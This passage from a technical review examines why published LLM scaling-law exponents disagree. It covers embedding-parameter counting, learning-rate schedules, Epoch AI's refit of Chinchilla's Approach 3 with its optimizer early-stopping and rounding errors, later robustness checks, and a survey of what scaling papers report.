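where N here leaves out embeddings. For a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters the cube root is 100, so embeddings add 4.7 million. For one with 1 billion they add 47 million, less than 5 percent of the total.

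The next table shows the consequences for those two models, calculated with the constants that Epoch AI, a research institute, obtained by refitting DeepMind's data. With total parameters, these constants give an exponent of 0.51.

| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedding parameters | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Total parameters | 5.7 million | 1.05 billion | 182 |
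| Best tokens, all parameters counted in compute | 168 million | 23.7 billion | 141 |
| Best tokens, embeddings left out of compute | 1.5 billion | 25.8 billion | 17 |

With embeddings included, model size grows by a factor of 182 and data by a factor of 141. Compute grows by their product, about 25,700, so the exponent relating size to compute is 0.51 (25,700^0.51 ≈ 182). With embeddings left out, size appears to grow by a factor of 1,000. The exponent would have risen to 0.58 if the optimal token counts had stayed the same.

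But they do change, because leaving out embedding parameters also affects which model looks best for a given compute budget. Adding 1 percent to the small model's non-embedding parameters raises its total by only 0.45 percent, so the loss falls by less than half as much as the calculation with all parameters would predict, while the counted compute still rises by the full 1 percent. Using that compute for more tokens therefore lowers the loss more, and the best amount of data rises almost ninefold for the small model but only 9 percent for the large one. Data now appears to grow only 17-fold between the two models, and the exponent becomes 0.71.

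The true relation between non-embedding size and non-embedding compute therefore curves on a logarithmic plot, whereas a power law would be a straight line. Pearce and Song's formula gives a local exponent of 0.76 at 1,000 non-embedding parameters, 0.96 at 1 million, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion. The exponent approaches 0.51 for very large models. A researcher who fits a straight line to the lower part of this curve gets too steep a slope, and extrapolating the line carries the error to sizes where embeddings hardly matter.

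Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, to match OpenAI's range. They fitted an exponent of 0.78 using Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 using DeepMind's published constants. Both are close to OpenAI's 0.73, even though the formula with DeepMind's constants has an exponent of 0.46.

Pearce and Song made a similar calculation for the lowest loss at each compute budget. OpenAI had reported that this loss falls as compute to the power 0.057. DeepMind's formula, with the corrected constants, implies a power of 0.178, but that applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E, and OpenAI's curve has no floor. When they fitted OpenAI's type of curve to their simulated data, they got 0.069, so most of this disagreement also disappears.

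As a check, they trained five tiny models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters on text from books. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. Both analyses used the same models, losses and tokens, so only the counting could have caused the difference. But embeddings make up most of a model at this size, so the experiment shows the effect at its strongest.

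When Pearce and Song counted all the parameters, they got DeepMind's exponent from models even smaller than most of OpenAI's. Small models, which Hoffmann and colleagues had listed as a second reason for the disagreement, therefore need not distort the result unless the parameter count is incomplete or the settings are poor.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two papers describe the missing last layer differently, but for OpenAI's models the omission is mostly the same, because one table served as both embedding and last layer. Pearce and Song recommend counting total parameters, but Porian's team counts the last layer and leaves out the input embeddings, which need almost no compute. The difference can matter in a model with separate tables. The smallest model in Porian's study has 5.2 million parameters by the team's count and about 10 million in total, so using the total in 6ND would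 nearly double its estimated compute. Anyone comparing two published exponents needs to know which count each one used.

The two papers also disagree on how much the omission explains, and they cannot both be right about the size of its effect at OpenAI's scale. In Pearce and Song's simulation, the omission raises the exponent by about 0.27, from 0.51 to 0.78, which leaves nothing for the warmup to explain. In Porian's runs, counting the last layer lowers the exponent by 0.13, and the omission and the long warmup together add 0.22 to the tuned result.

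The range of models probably explains part of this. The simulation includes models with as few as 790 non-embedding parameters, whereas Porian's smallest has about 331,000 by OpenAI's count. Pearce and Song therefore had to apply DeepMind's formula to models with about 440,000 total parameters, a hundredth the size of the smallest on DeepMind's list. Nobody had tested the formula on models that small. It also has no term for warmup or batch size, so the simulation could not have detected a problem with either.

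For these reasons, Porian's runs are better evidence of how much each error contributed. They include the warmup that OpenAI used, and they reproduce both of its exponents, 0.88 before the batch-size adjustment and 0.73 after it. Pearce and Song explain only the second. Their calculation proves that incomplete counting can turn an exponent near 0.5 into one near 0.75 without any fault in the training. They needed only published information, so a reader could have done most of the work without training a model.

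Pearce and Song regard the papers as complementary and describe their own finding as the main, "first-order" cause. They list other differences between the original studies that neither team isolated, including the text, the tokenizers and how the models represent a token's position. Porian's results on two datasets suggest that the choice of text has a small effect, but DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, where Porian's team got 0.518. Porian's team suspects, but did not test, that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the dataset is small for the compute DeepSeek used.

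### What became of the learning-rate explanation

DeepMind was right that OpenAI's overlong learning-rate schedule inflated the losses of short runs. Porian's team also found that decaying the learning rate lowers the loss substantially, and that the benefit grows with compute.

The inflated losses could have tilted the rule towards larger models only if they affected some model sizes more than others. If the missing decay raised the loss of every model at a given budget by about the same amount, the whole IsoFLOP curve would shift upward and its lowest point would stay at the same model size. The measurements are close to that case. Adding the right decay changed the exponent by 0.03 out of a total gap of 0.34, and the tuned models reached 0.497 with no decay at all, so correcting the rule did not require matching the decay.

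Pearce and Song found the same with their tiny models. A constant learning rate, chosen separately for each size, gave 0.49. One cosine schedule per model, similar to OpenAI's method, gave 0.46, and six schedules of different lengths, similar to DeepMind's, gave 0.49. Going from OpenAI's method to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, but under the hypothesis it should have fallen. Using a single learning rate for all sizes distorted the exponent more, giving 0.58. Both teams worked at small scale. Learning-rate decay affects the loss more as compute grows, so it might also affect the exponent more at much higher budgets, but that could not explain OpenAI's result, which came from small models.

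Porian and colleagues take DeepMind's hypothesis to be about learning-rate decay, because DeepMind's supporting experiment varied only the decay and kept the warmup fixed. They also cite two papers from 2024 and an online explainer from 2023 that read it the same way. They reject a more generous reading that would include warmup, which is part of a learning-rate schedule and did distort OpenAI's exponent.

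The explanation still appears in teaching material. Undated University of Maryland course slides titled *scaling laws* state without qualification that OpenAI's laws are flawed because all its runs used the same schedule. The slides may predate the two 2024 papers. If so, whoever wrote them had little else to draw on, since Porian's team knew of no other published explanation before its own.

Readers also still find the hypothesis in the Chinchilla paper, next to a result that has held up. Its practical advice, to match the schedule to the run, is sound. A lab that believes the wrong explanation will still train a model close to the right size, so it has little chance to discover the mistake. The mistake matters more to someone who uses the explanation to design a new scaling study. That person would do separate runs at every budget, which roughly doubled the compute in Porian's experiments,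 and could still get an exponent near 0.6 by leaving the batch size and learning rate untuned.

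## Refitting from a published figure: the error in Chinchilla's third estimate

Pearce and Song ran their calculation with two sets of constants for DeepMind's loss formula because outside researchers had shown that the published set was wrong. The second set comes from Epoch AI. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt part of DeepMind's data from one of its graphs, without training any models, and repeated Approach 3, which fits a single formula to all the runs. DeepMind's Approach 3 had given a size exponent of 0.46. Theirs gave 0.513, which agrees with DeepMind's results from Approaches 1 and 2.

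### Reading the runs off a graph

Hoffmann and colleagues had not released the losses of their individual runs, but they had plotted many of the runs in the figure that illustrates Approach 3. Each run is a dot whose horizontal position shows the training compute, vertical position the model size, and color the final loss.

The figure is a vector graphic, so the file stores the coordinates and fill color of every dot. Besiroglu's team saved the preprint's PDF as SVG, a text format for vector graphics, and wrote a program to extract each dot's position and color. They converted positions into values using the axis labels, which on the vertical axis run from 100 million to 100 billion parameters. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. They matched each dot's color to the figure's color scale to get the loss. The number of tokens D follows from the compute C and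 the parameter count N, since D = C/(6N).

Loss is probably the least exact of these readings because it comes from a color scale, which has a limited number of distinct steps. The file gives positions to many decimal places.

The team recovered 245 of more than 400 runs. They left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter out of their main fit because the formula could not match them.

### Repeating the fit

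The refit follows DeepMind's method of searching over the logarithms of E, A and B instead of the constants themselves. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) explains that this keeps all three constants positive, as they must be to make physical sense, and avoids the numerical problems of adding terms that may differ by many orders of magnitude.

The refit also keeps DeepMind's penalty for errors, the Huber loss, with the boundary between small and large errors at 0.001. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that higher boundaries made the formula fit the small-budget runs too closely and predict larger runs badly, while lower ones made no difference.

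An optimizer called L-BFGS then looks for the constants with the lowest total penalty by repeatedly adjusting a set of starting values. DeepMind's grid of starting values had five each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B, which makes 4,500 combinations.

Besiroglu's team measured uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew a new sample of runs at random from the originals, allowing repeats, refit the formula, and did this many times. The spread of each constant's fitted values gives its standard error.

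| Quantity | DeepMind | Epoch AI refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Size exponent (a) | 0.454 | 0.513 | |
| Runs | over 400 | 240 | |

The constants for model size, A and α, agree to within one standard error, but the data exponent, β, and the loss floor, E, each differ by about four standard errors.

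B differs fivefold, but a larger B with a larger β can give much the same penalty over the range of the data, so B and β have to be compared together. At 100 billion tokens, the data penalty B/D^β is 0.30 with DeepMind's constants and 0.20 with the refitted ones. Adding E gives 2.00 and 2.01. The two formulas therefore predict nearly the same loss there, but under the refit more of that loss is permanent and less could be removed with further data.

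Besiroglu's team dropped five runs because they fit badly, a choice that a checker should question. In an appendix to their revised paper, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they repeated the fit with all 245 runs and concluded that the main results stood. DeepMind's constants still failed, with a p-value of 6 × 10^-50. But β rose to 0.452, and B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the five runs strongly influence the data term. The appendix lists a size exponent of 0.512 and an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit, but neither figure follows from the constants printed with it. With α at 0.345 and β at 0.452, the exponent is 0.567, and the optimum at Chinchilla's budget is about 6 tokens per parameter. The refit's support for a ratio near 20 therefore depends on the 240-run version.

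### Three signs of trouble

The team first noticed that DeepMind's formula missed the data systematically. Residuals, the gaps between each run's predicted and actual loss, scatter around zero when a fit is good. Those from DeepMind's published constants were off center, while those from the refit were centered on zero.

DeepMind's formula from Approach 3 was also inconsistent with how it had trained Chinchilla. DeepMind used 20 tokens per parameter, but Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio implied by the formula at about 70. They did not state a compute budget for that figure, although the ratio depends on the budget. With DeepMind's unrounded constants, the ratio reaches 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times Chinchilla's compute.

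This contradiction was already visible in 2022, in a table in the Chinchilla paper's appendix. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the best amount of training data is 1.5 trillion tokens by Approach 1, 1.7 trillion by Approach 2 and 4.1 trillion by Approach 3. For 10 trillion parameters, Approach 3 gives a figure 6.6 times that of Approach 1. (The table's compute budgets should be recalculated before reuse, because the Approach 3 budget for 175 billion parameters is a tenth of the correct value.) Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the gap, attributed it to slight curvature in their data, and called the three sets of predictions comparable.

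The last sign of error was DeepMind's confidence interval for Approach 3's exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and this one is roughly 50 times narrower than 240 runs can support. An interval that narrow would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. The team's paper gives the multiplier as 2,116, which would mean about 508,000 runs, but either total is over a thousand times the number DeepMind probably had.

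DeepMind estimated uncertainty from 100 random samples of 80 percent of the data, but this method does not account for an interval this narrow. If DeepMind drew each sample without repeating data points, the samples overlapped so much that the interval would be about half its proper width, which leaves a factor of 25 unexplained. The interval also excludes the paper's headline estimate of 0.46. DeepMind's unrounded α and β give an exponent between 0.456 and 0.457, which is outside the interval too.

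### Why the optimizer stopped early

DeepMind's code averaged the Huber loss over the runs when it should have summed it. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't move the minimum, but it can change where the optimizer stops, because the test for being close enough to the minimum depends on the size of the values.

If the formula misses a run's loss by 1 percent, the Huber penalty for that run is 0.001 × (0.01 − 0.0005), or about 0.00001. The penalties for 240 such runs add up to about 0.0023, but their average is still about 0.00001.

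DeepMind used the L-BFGS-B optimizer with its default settings. In SciPy, the usual Python library for such work, those settings end the search once a step lowers a small objective by less than about 2 × 10^-9, or once the objective's slope with respect to every constant is below 10^-5. The Huber loss for each run changes by at most 0.001 per unit change in the logarithm of the prediction, however bad the fit. The slopes for different runs also partly cancel, because some are positive and others negative. Their average can therefore fall below 10^-5 while the constants are still far from their best values. Summing the loss over 240 runs instead of averaging it would make the slope 240 times as steep, and the search would continue.

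Stopping too early probably also explains why the errors fell on E, B and β. Raising the floor, E, while lowering the data penalty, set by B and β, barely changes the predicted losses. The objective is therefore nearly flat in that direction, and a search that stops on shallow slopes will end partway. This would also account for the narrow interval, since DeepMind's 100 refits used the same stopping rule and very similar data, so the searches could stop at nearly the same place. If so, the interval reflected where the optimizer stopped rather than how precisely the data determined the exponent.

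The best evidence for this cause is that Besiroglu's team got DeepMind's published law from their reconstructed data when they averaged the penalty and kept the default settings. This also answers the objections that the colors were too imprecise for the refit and that 245 runs might not represent the full set. If either problem had caused the difference, repeating DeepMind's mistake on the reconstructed data would not have produced the published law.

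*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) also writes the Approach 3 objective as an average and minimizes it with SciPy's default settings, following what it calls common practice. Whether its fits stopped early depends on the data and the starting points. A simple test is to multiply the objective by a thousand and run the fit again. If the constants change, the first search stopped too early.

### What rounding added

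A second problem, separate from the optimizer, is rounding. The Chinchilla paper's text gives α as 0.34 and β as 0.28, but the preprint's source files contain more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β to 0.28 raises the data penalty by 13 percent (a factor of (10^11)^0.0049), from 0.30 to 0.34.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, a typical size for these experiments, DeepMind's unrounded formula and the refit both predict a loss of 2.53, while the rounded formula predicts 2.58. That 2 percent error is 20 times the threshold at which the Huber loss begins to treat a run as an outlier, and it goes in the same direction for run after run. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore attribute most of the poor fit to rounding. They advise that several significant figures are not enough for exponents applied to numbers this large.

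They also tested whether rounding explained the whole difference between DeepMind's constants and their own best fit. They treated the Huber loss as if it came from a probability distribution of errors, which let them calculate how likely the data were under any set of constants. They then compared their fit with DeepMind's constants, rounded and unrounded, letting the overall size of the errors vary freely in each case. The unrounded constants did much better than the rounded ones but were still significantly worse than the best fit.

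Their revised paper is slightly inconsistent about this. It reports that, according to DeepMind's authors, early stopping caused all three problems, yet it attributes most of the first to rounding. Rounding pushed the residuals off center, while early stopping produced the wrong exponent and the narrow interval and accounts for most of the excess in tokens per parameter.

### The optimum at Chinchilla's budget

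Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens come to 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10^22. The best model size is N = G·(C/6)^a. With the refitted constants to four decimal places,

αA/βB = (0.3478 × 482.01)/(0.3658 × 2085.43) = 0.220

G = 0.220^(1/0.7136) = 0.120

a = 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.5126

N = 0.120 × (9.8 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 73 billion

and dividing C/6 by N gives 1.34 trillion tokens. The other rows of the table come from the same steps. The last row is the model that DeepMind built.

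| Constants | α | β | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI refit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 73.0 billion | 1.34 trillion | 18 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40.7 billion | 2.41 trillion | 59 |
| DeepMind, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32.5 billion | 3.02 trillion | 93 |
| Chinchilla as trained | | | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The unrounded row matches the 40 billion parameters that DeepMind projected with Approach 3 for Gopher's similar budget, so DeepMind must have used the precise constants in its own calculation. Readers who copied the rounded formula from the paper's text got a less accurate optimum than DeepMind's.

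### What the correction changed and what it confirmed

The refitted exponent still supports the Chinchilla rule that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the refit gives an optimal model size within 5 percent of the one DeepMind trained. DeepMind had chosen a size near the top of the range from its three approaches, so the faulty estimate had little effect on its own model.

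Approach 3 uses the final losses of the same runs as the other two approaches, so any flaw in how DeepMind trained its models would affect all three. The refit therefore shows that DeepMind's data are consistent with DeepMind's rule, but this agreement is not a new measurement of the rule. The refit also makes Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation for Approach 3's low figure unnecessary, though the curve they saw in the Approach 1 results is a separate observation.

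The refit also has more uncertainty than DeepMind reported for the original. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter were consistent with their fit. At a fixed budget, that tenfold range allows model sizes to differ by a factor of 3.2. DeepMind's unrounded constants give about 92 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP, far above that range.

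The refit changed the formula, which for many purposes is the more useful result. Approaches 1 and 2 only show which model is best for a given training budget, while the formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data. A developer needs that prediction when deciding how far to train a small model past its optimum so that it costs less to run. Several later papers, including some by Epoch AI, had used DeepMind's constants for such calculations.

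The error matters when a lab decides whether to train on more data. Suppose a lab considers training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens, twice the 1.4 trillion used for Chinchilla. DeepMind's unrounded formula predicts that the extra data will lower the loss by 0.025, while the refit predicts 0.017. The original formula overstates the benefit by about half.

### The exchange with DeepMind's authors

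Besiroglu's team asked the Chinchilla authors for help before publishing and got no answer. The team posted its preprint on April 15, 2024, and Epoch AI put a summary on its website two days later. The team could show that the constants were wrong but could not yet explain why. The summary lists the poor fit as the first problem and does not mention rounding.

After the criticism became public, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, acknowledged on Twitter on April 18 that the code had a bug. The Chinchilla authors also told the Epoch AI researchers what the mistake was, which let the team reproduce it. In their revised paper of May 15, the researchers credit Borgeaud with explaining the early stopping.

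The graph contained enough data to show that the constants were wrong, but finding the cause required DeepMind's cooperation. The Chinchilla paper's equations show a sum over runs, as they should, and nothing in the paper reveals the averaging. Epoch AI made its work easier to check by publishing the reconstructed data and the code for both the extraction and the fit. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a blog post from late April 2024, compared Epoch AI's model sizes with a separate reading of the PDF. The two differed by about 10 percent, but only because the blogger had taken a reference line to mark 40 billion parameters when it marks 39.554 billion.

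## Checking the corrections themselves

Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula depended on model sizes read off a graph, and a blogger disputed that reading within two weeks. Later researchers questioned DeepMind's parameter counts, the parabolas in Approach 2 and the formula behind Approach 3. Some of these checks contained mistakes too.

### Epoch AI's reading of the graph

The blogger behind Shape of Code found the 10 percent gap only in the model sizes. The compute values, which the blogger took directly from DeepMind's PDF, agreed with Epoch AI's to five decimal places.

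The graph's vertical axis has labels but no tick marks. Epoch AI's code placed each value at the estimated middle of its label, and the blogger blamed the gap on that estimate. But the blogger's scale used the top edge of the graph, at 100 billion parameters, and the dashed line, which the blogger mistakenly placed at 40 billion. Tamay Besiroglu, the refit's lead author, replied that the line was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and the blogger confirmed this from a neighboring graph.

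Epoch AI's coordinates agree. A tenfold change in model size takes up 97.418 units, and the line lies 39.241 units below the 100 billion mark, which puts it at 100 billion / 10^(39.241/97.418), or 39.55 billion. The blogger's 1 percent mistake stretched the whole scale slightly, so the error grew with distance from the top edge, to more than 9 percent for the smallest models.

Epoch AI's extraction was therefore sound, although the blogger still claims at the start of the post that it contained errors. The mistaken sizes would hardly have changed the result anyway. When the blogger refitted the formula with them, A rose from 514 to 549, while E, α and β stayed the same to two decimal places. In a bootstrap version of the fit, all five constants moved by about one standard error or less.

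### Chinchilla's parameter counts

Both DeepMind's fit and Epoch AI's assume that DeepMind counted its models' parameters correctly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the counts for DeepMind's 50 listed models from each model's depth, width and other dimensions. The standard formula adds the embedding table to the parameters in each layer, including four matrices for attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. Its counts were 3.6 to 15.2 percent lower than DeepMind's across the 50 models.

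Counting five attention matrices per layer reproduced 44 of the 50 published parameter counts, and the largest remaining gap was 8.7 percent. DeepMind published a count of 16.18 billion parameters for the biggest model. The five-matrix formula gives the same count, while the standard formula gives 14.95 billion.

Schaeffer's team refitted the loss formula with each of the three sets of counts. The five constants did not differ significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by 1.2 with DeepMind's counts and by 0.6 with the standard formula, but the uncertainty is too large to tell these trends apart. The team used Epoch AI's code and reconstructed runs, so its ratio is not independent evidence for Epoch AI's refit.

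The team then distorted the counts deliberately, in four ways, to see how wrong they could be before the conclusions changed.

| Distortion of the parameter counts | Effect on the fitted size term | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same number | A changes, α barely moves | Level shifts, trend stays flat |
| Add the same number to every count, or subtract it | α rises with the amount added, from 0.199 to 0.481 | Ratio rises with compute after adding, falls after subtracting |
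| Stretch or squeeze the gaps between small and large models | Stretching lowers α, squeezing raises it | Ratio falls with compute after stretching, rises after squeezing |
| Add random noise | α and A drift down, uncertainty grows | Level rises, trend stays roughly flat |

Adding a constant to every model's parameter count, or subtracting one, tilts the trend because it affects small models most. The largest constant tried was about 40 million parameters. Adding that many nearly doubles the smallest model's count but changes the largest model's by less than 0.3 percent. If β stays at Epoch AI's 0.366, the extreme values of α give size exponents of 0.65 after subtracting and 0.43 after adding. Leaving embeddings out of N is one such subtraction, so the result supports Pearce and Song's explanation of OpenAI's exponent.

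Raising the ratios between model sizes to a power s divides α by s. With s = 1.1, a tenfold difference in size becomes 12.6-fold, and Epoch AI's size exponent rises from 0.513 to 0.537. The blogger's misread line shrank these ratios, but with s = 0.988, too close to 1 to matter.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's results withstand sizable errors. This is true of the ambiguity they found, because the published counts are all too high by roughly similar percentages, which is close to multiplying every count by a constant. But the results would not withstand every error of the same average size. For example, a 10 percent error that affected only the small models would change the slope of the trend.

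### Why Approach 2's parabolas miss the optimum

In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, from March 2026, Eric Czech and colleagues showed that the lowest point of Approach 2's parabola can miss the best model size even when the data contain no noise. They generated losses from known formulas, at five compute budgets with 15 model sizes each. Approach 2 recovered the exact optimum when α and β were equal, but missed it when they used DeepMind's rounded values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

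The cause is the shape of the IsoFLOP curve. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size, so that w is zero at the optimum. Near that point, DeepMind's formula gives

L ≈ L_min + K·(w² − ((α−β)/3)·w³)

where K is a positive constant. The w² term alone would be a parabola. The w³ term has opposite signs on the two sides of the optimum, so it makes the curve lopsided. If α is larger than β, the loss climbs faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola cannot be lopsided, and the best-fitting one has its lowest point too far towards the gentler slope, at a model that is too large. If α and β are equal, the w³ term vanishes.

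Wide sampling makes the error worse because w³ grows faster than w². To a first approximation, the fitted minimum moves by

shift in w ≈ ((α−β)/6) × (mean of w⁴ / mean of w²)

For 15 model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from half to twice the best size (a ±2x grid), the ratio of means is 0.33 and the shift is 0.003, an error of 0.3 percent. For a ±16x grid, the ratio of means is 5.24 and the shift is 0.052, which makes the fitted model 5.4 percent too large and its token count 5.1 percent too low.

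Czech's team reports errors of 0.3 percent and 4.1 percent for these two grids. The 4.1 percent is the error in the fitted power law's intercept, which is a logarithm. For tokens, the team reports an error of 5.1 percent. On a more lopsided curve, with α about three times β, the token error on the ±16x grid reaches 23 percent.

The shift depends only on α, β and the grid, so it is the same at every budget. Approach 2 therefore still gets the right exponent but a wrong coefficient.

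Off-center sampling causes an error even when α and β are equal. Researchers have to guess the best size before placing a grid around it. The curve bends more sharply away from the optimum, so a parabola fitted there has its lowest point too close to the center of the grid. With both exponents at 0.31, a very narrow grid centered on three times the best token count would overestimate that count by about 4 percent. Wider grids reduce this error but increase the error from the curve's lopsidedness, so no width avoids both.

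If the grid is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again unaffected. If the grid is further off at larger budgets, the exponent changes too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Czech's team sees signs of both problems in the curves that DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek published, but does not measure how much they distorted each lab's exponent. After the team filtered off-center points and weakly curved budgets out of Meta's Llama 3 data, Approaches 2 and 3 nearly agreed and the deadweight compute loss fell almost to zero.

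For text models, off-center sampling is probably a more serious problem than lopsidedness. Epoch AI's α and β are so close that lopsidedness would move the optimum by less than 2 percent, even on a ±16x grid.

### Fitting the formula directly

Approach 3 avoids parabolas, but its search over five constants can stop early, as DeepMind's did. Czech's team searches over only two, α and β, because ordinary least squares finds the best E, A and B exactly for any given values of those two. In one example, the five-constant objective curved 3.5 × 10^11 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. With two constants that ratio was about 11, which makes the search much less likely to stop early.

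The team compared the methods on 9,216 sets of noisy artificial data. The worst error in the size exponent was 716 percent for Approach 2, 44 percent for Approach 3 as DeepMind specified it, and 34 percent for the two-constant search. These conditions were deliberately harsh, with a very lopsided curve, grids that drifted off center and, in most cases, more noise than real experiments have. Under ideal conditions all the methods were right on average, but the variance of Approach 2's estimates was about eight times as high.

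To test its code, the team also fitted 217 of Chinchilla's reconstructed runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. The results differ from Epoch AI's main refit. The table's last column shows what each fit's constants imply at Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Fit to Chinchilla's reconstructed runs | Size exponent | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 240 runs | 0.513 | 18 |
| Epoch AI, all 245 runs | 0.567 | 6 |
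| Czech's team, 217 runs, fitted to the loss | 0.567 | 6 |
| Czech's team, 217 runs, fitted to the logarithm of the loss | 0.557 | 8 |

Besiroglu and colleagues present their refit's agreement with Approaches 1 and 2 as a main result, but that agreement depends on which runs are included in the fit. Their diagnosis of DeepMind's error doesn't depend on that choice, because the estimate in every row is at least about as far from DeepMind's published 0.454 as it is from 0.50.

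Li and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they refitted several datasets, including this one. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and fitting only runs with at least 22 gave a ratio above 22. A dataset that covers only one side of the optimum can produce a ratio on that side, so a checker should look at the range of ratios in the data before trusting the fitted one.

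The search's starting point also affected the result. When Li's team started from DeepMind's published constants, the search ended close to them, even though a search from the full grid of starting points found a better fit.

### A formula in which size and data interact

In *Skaling*, a Meta paper dated August 10, 2026, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues argue that DeepMind's formula fails in general when model size and training data are badly out of balance. That might explain why the formula did not fit the five runs that Epoch AI dropped.

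Because DeepMind's formula simply adds its two penalties, an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on ten billion tokens or a trillion. The Meta team tested this assumption on the runs published with Farseer, the alternative formula from 2025. They estimated the slopes of the loss surface without assuming a formula, and found that extra parameters generally help more when there is more data. To allow for this, they raise the sum of the two penalties to a power:

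L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is DeepMind's formula. With k below 1, more data makes each added parameter more valuable. OpenAI's 2020 formula also raised a sum of size and data terms to a power, but it set that power equal to the data exponent, while k here is a free parameter.

The fitted value of k was 0.41 on Farseer's runs and 0.31 on Meta's own grid of 134 runs. The next table shows each formula's average percentage error in predicting the loss of larger runs after being fitted to smaller ones.

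| Runs predicted | DeepMind's formula | Coupled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Farseer, more data | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Farseer, larger models and more data | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Meta's grid, larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Meta's grid, more data | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Meta's grid, larger models and more data | 5.17 | 0.70 |
| Chinchilla, larger models | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Chinchilla, more data | 0.63 | 0.51 |

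The coupled formula clearly does better on Meta's grid, but on Farseer's largest runs the gain is within the variation between repeated fits. On Chinchilla's runs, k is about 0.77 and neither formula is consistently better, so the coupling at most partly explains the five dropped runs. Videau and colleagues suggest that k differs between datasets partly because of training settings. They set the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of model size and data, which DeepMind did not do.

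The coupled formula may also reduce the compute needed for checking. The team fitted it using only small models trained on varying amounts of data and larger models trained on little data. On Meta's grid, these runs took about a fifth of the full grid's compute, and the coupled formula predicted the largest runs with an average error of 1.15 percent. DeepMind's formula, fitted to the same runs, was off by 14.63 percent.

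Raising the sum to a power does not move the lowest point of an IsoFLOP curve, so the size exponent is still β/(α+β). But fitting the coupled formula gives different values of α and β, and so a different optimum. On Farseer's runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls with compute under the coupled formula (exponent −0.11) and rises under DeepMind's (exponent 0.03). Two estimates that assume neither formula show it falling, with exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. On Meta's own grid, the coupled formula implies a rising ratio, and the team concludes that the direction depends on the dataset.

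The paper claims in its main text that the two formulas' ratios of tokens to parameters differ 100-fold "at frontier compute scales", but its appendix does not support that figure. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepMind's formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the alternatives give 20 to 40, roughly a 10- to 19-fold gap. At the rate the two trends separate, compute would have to grow at least another 100,000-fold for the gap to reach 100-fold. Even the smaller gap is a long extrapolation, since 2 × 10^25 FLOP is almost 5,000 times the largest compute budget in Farseer's main grid.

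### What scaling papers leave out

These checks were possible because DeepMind had published a detailed graph and a table of model designs, and because later teams released data and code. Many papers include less. Li and colleagues surveyed what 51 papers on scaling included.

| Included in the paper | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
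| Definitions of the equation's variables | 36 |
| A description of how the models were evaluated | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Evaluation scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen papers do not describe the method used to count parameters or training compute, a choice that did much to distort OpenAI's exponent. The survey lists no code, scores or saved models for the OpenAI and DeepMind studies, and no details of OpenAI's curve fitting. When Li's team tried to fit OpenAI's formula, they repeatedly got an optimum of a single data point, which they attribute partly to the missing details.

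Even a careful survey can get these details of a paper wrong. Li's team lists DeepMind's parameter counts as excluding embeddings, but Schaeffer's team could reproduce most of the counts only by including the embedding table.

Li's team proposes a checklist for papers that publish a scaling law:

- The law: its equation, variables and fitted constants, where the equation comes from, and what it assumes about how the variables interact.
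- The training runs: how many, at which sizes, on how much data and whether any of it repeats; how the researchers counted parameters, tokens and compute; how they chose settings such as the learning rate, and whether these change with scale; and the training code.
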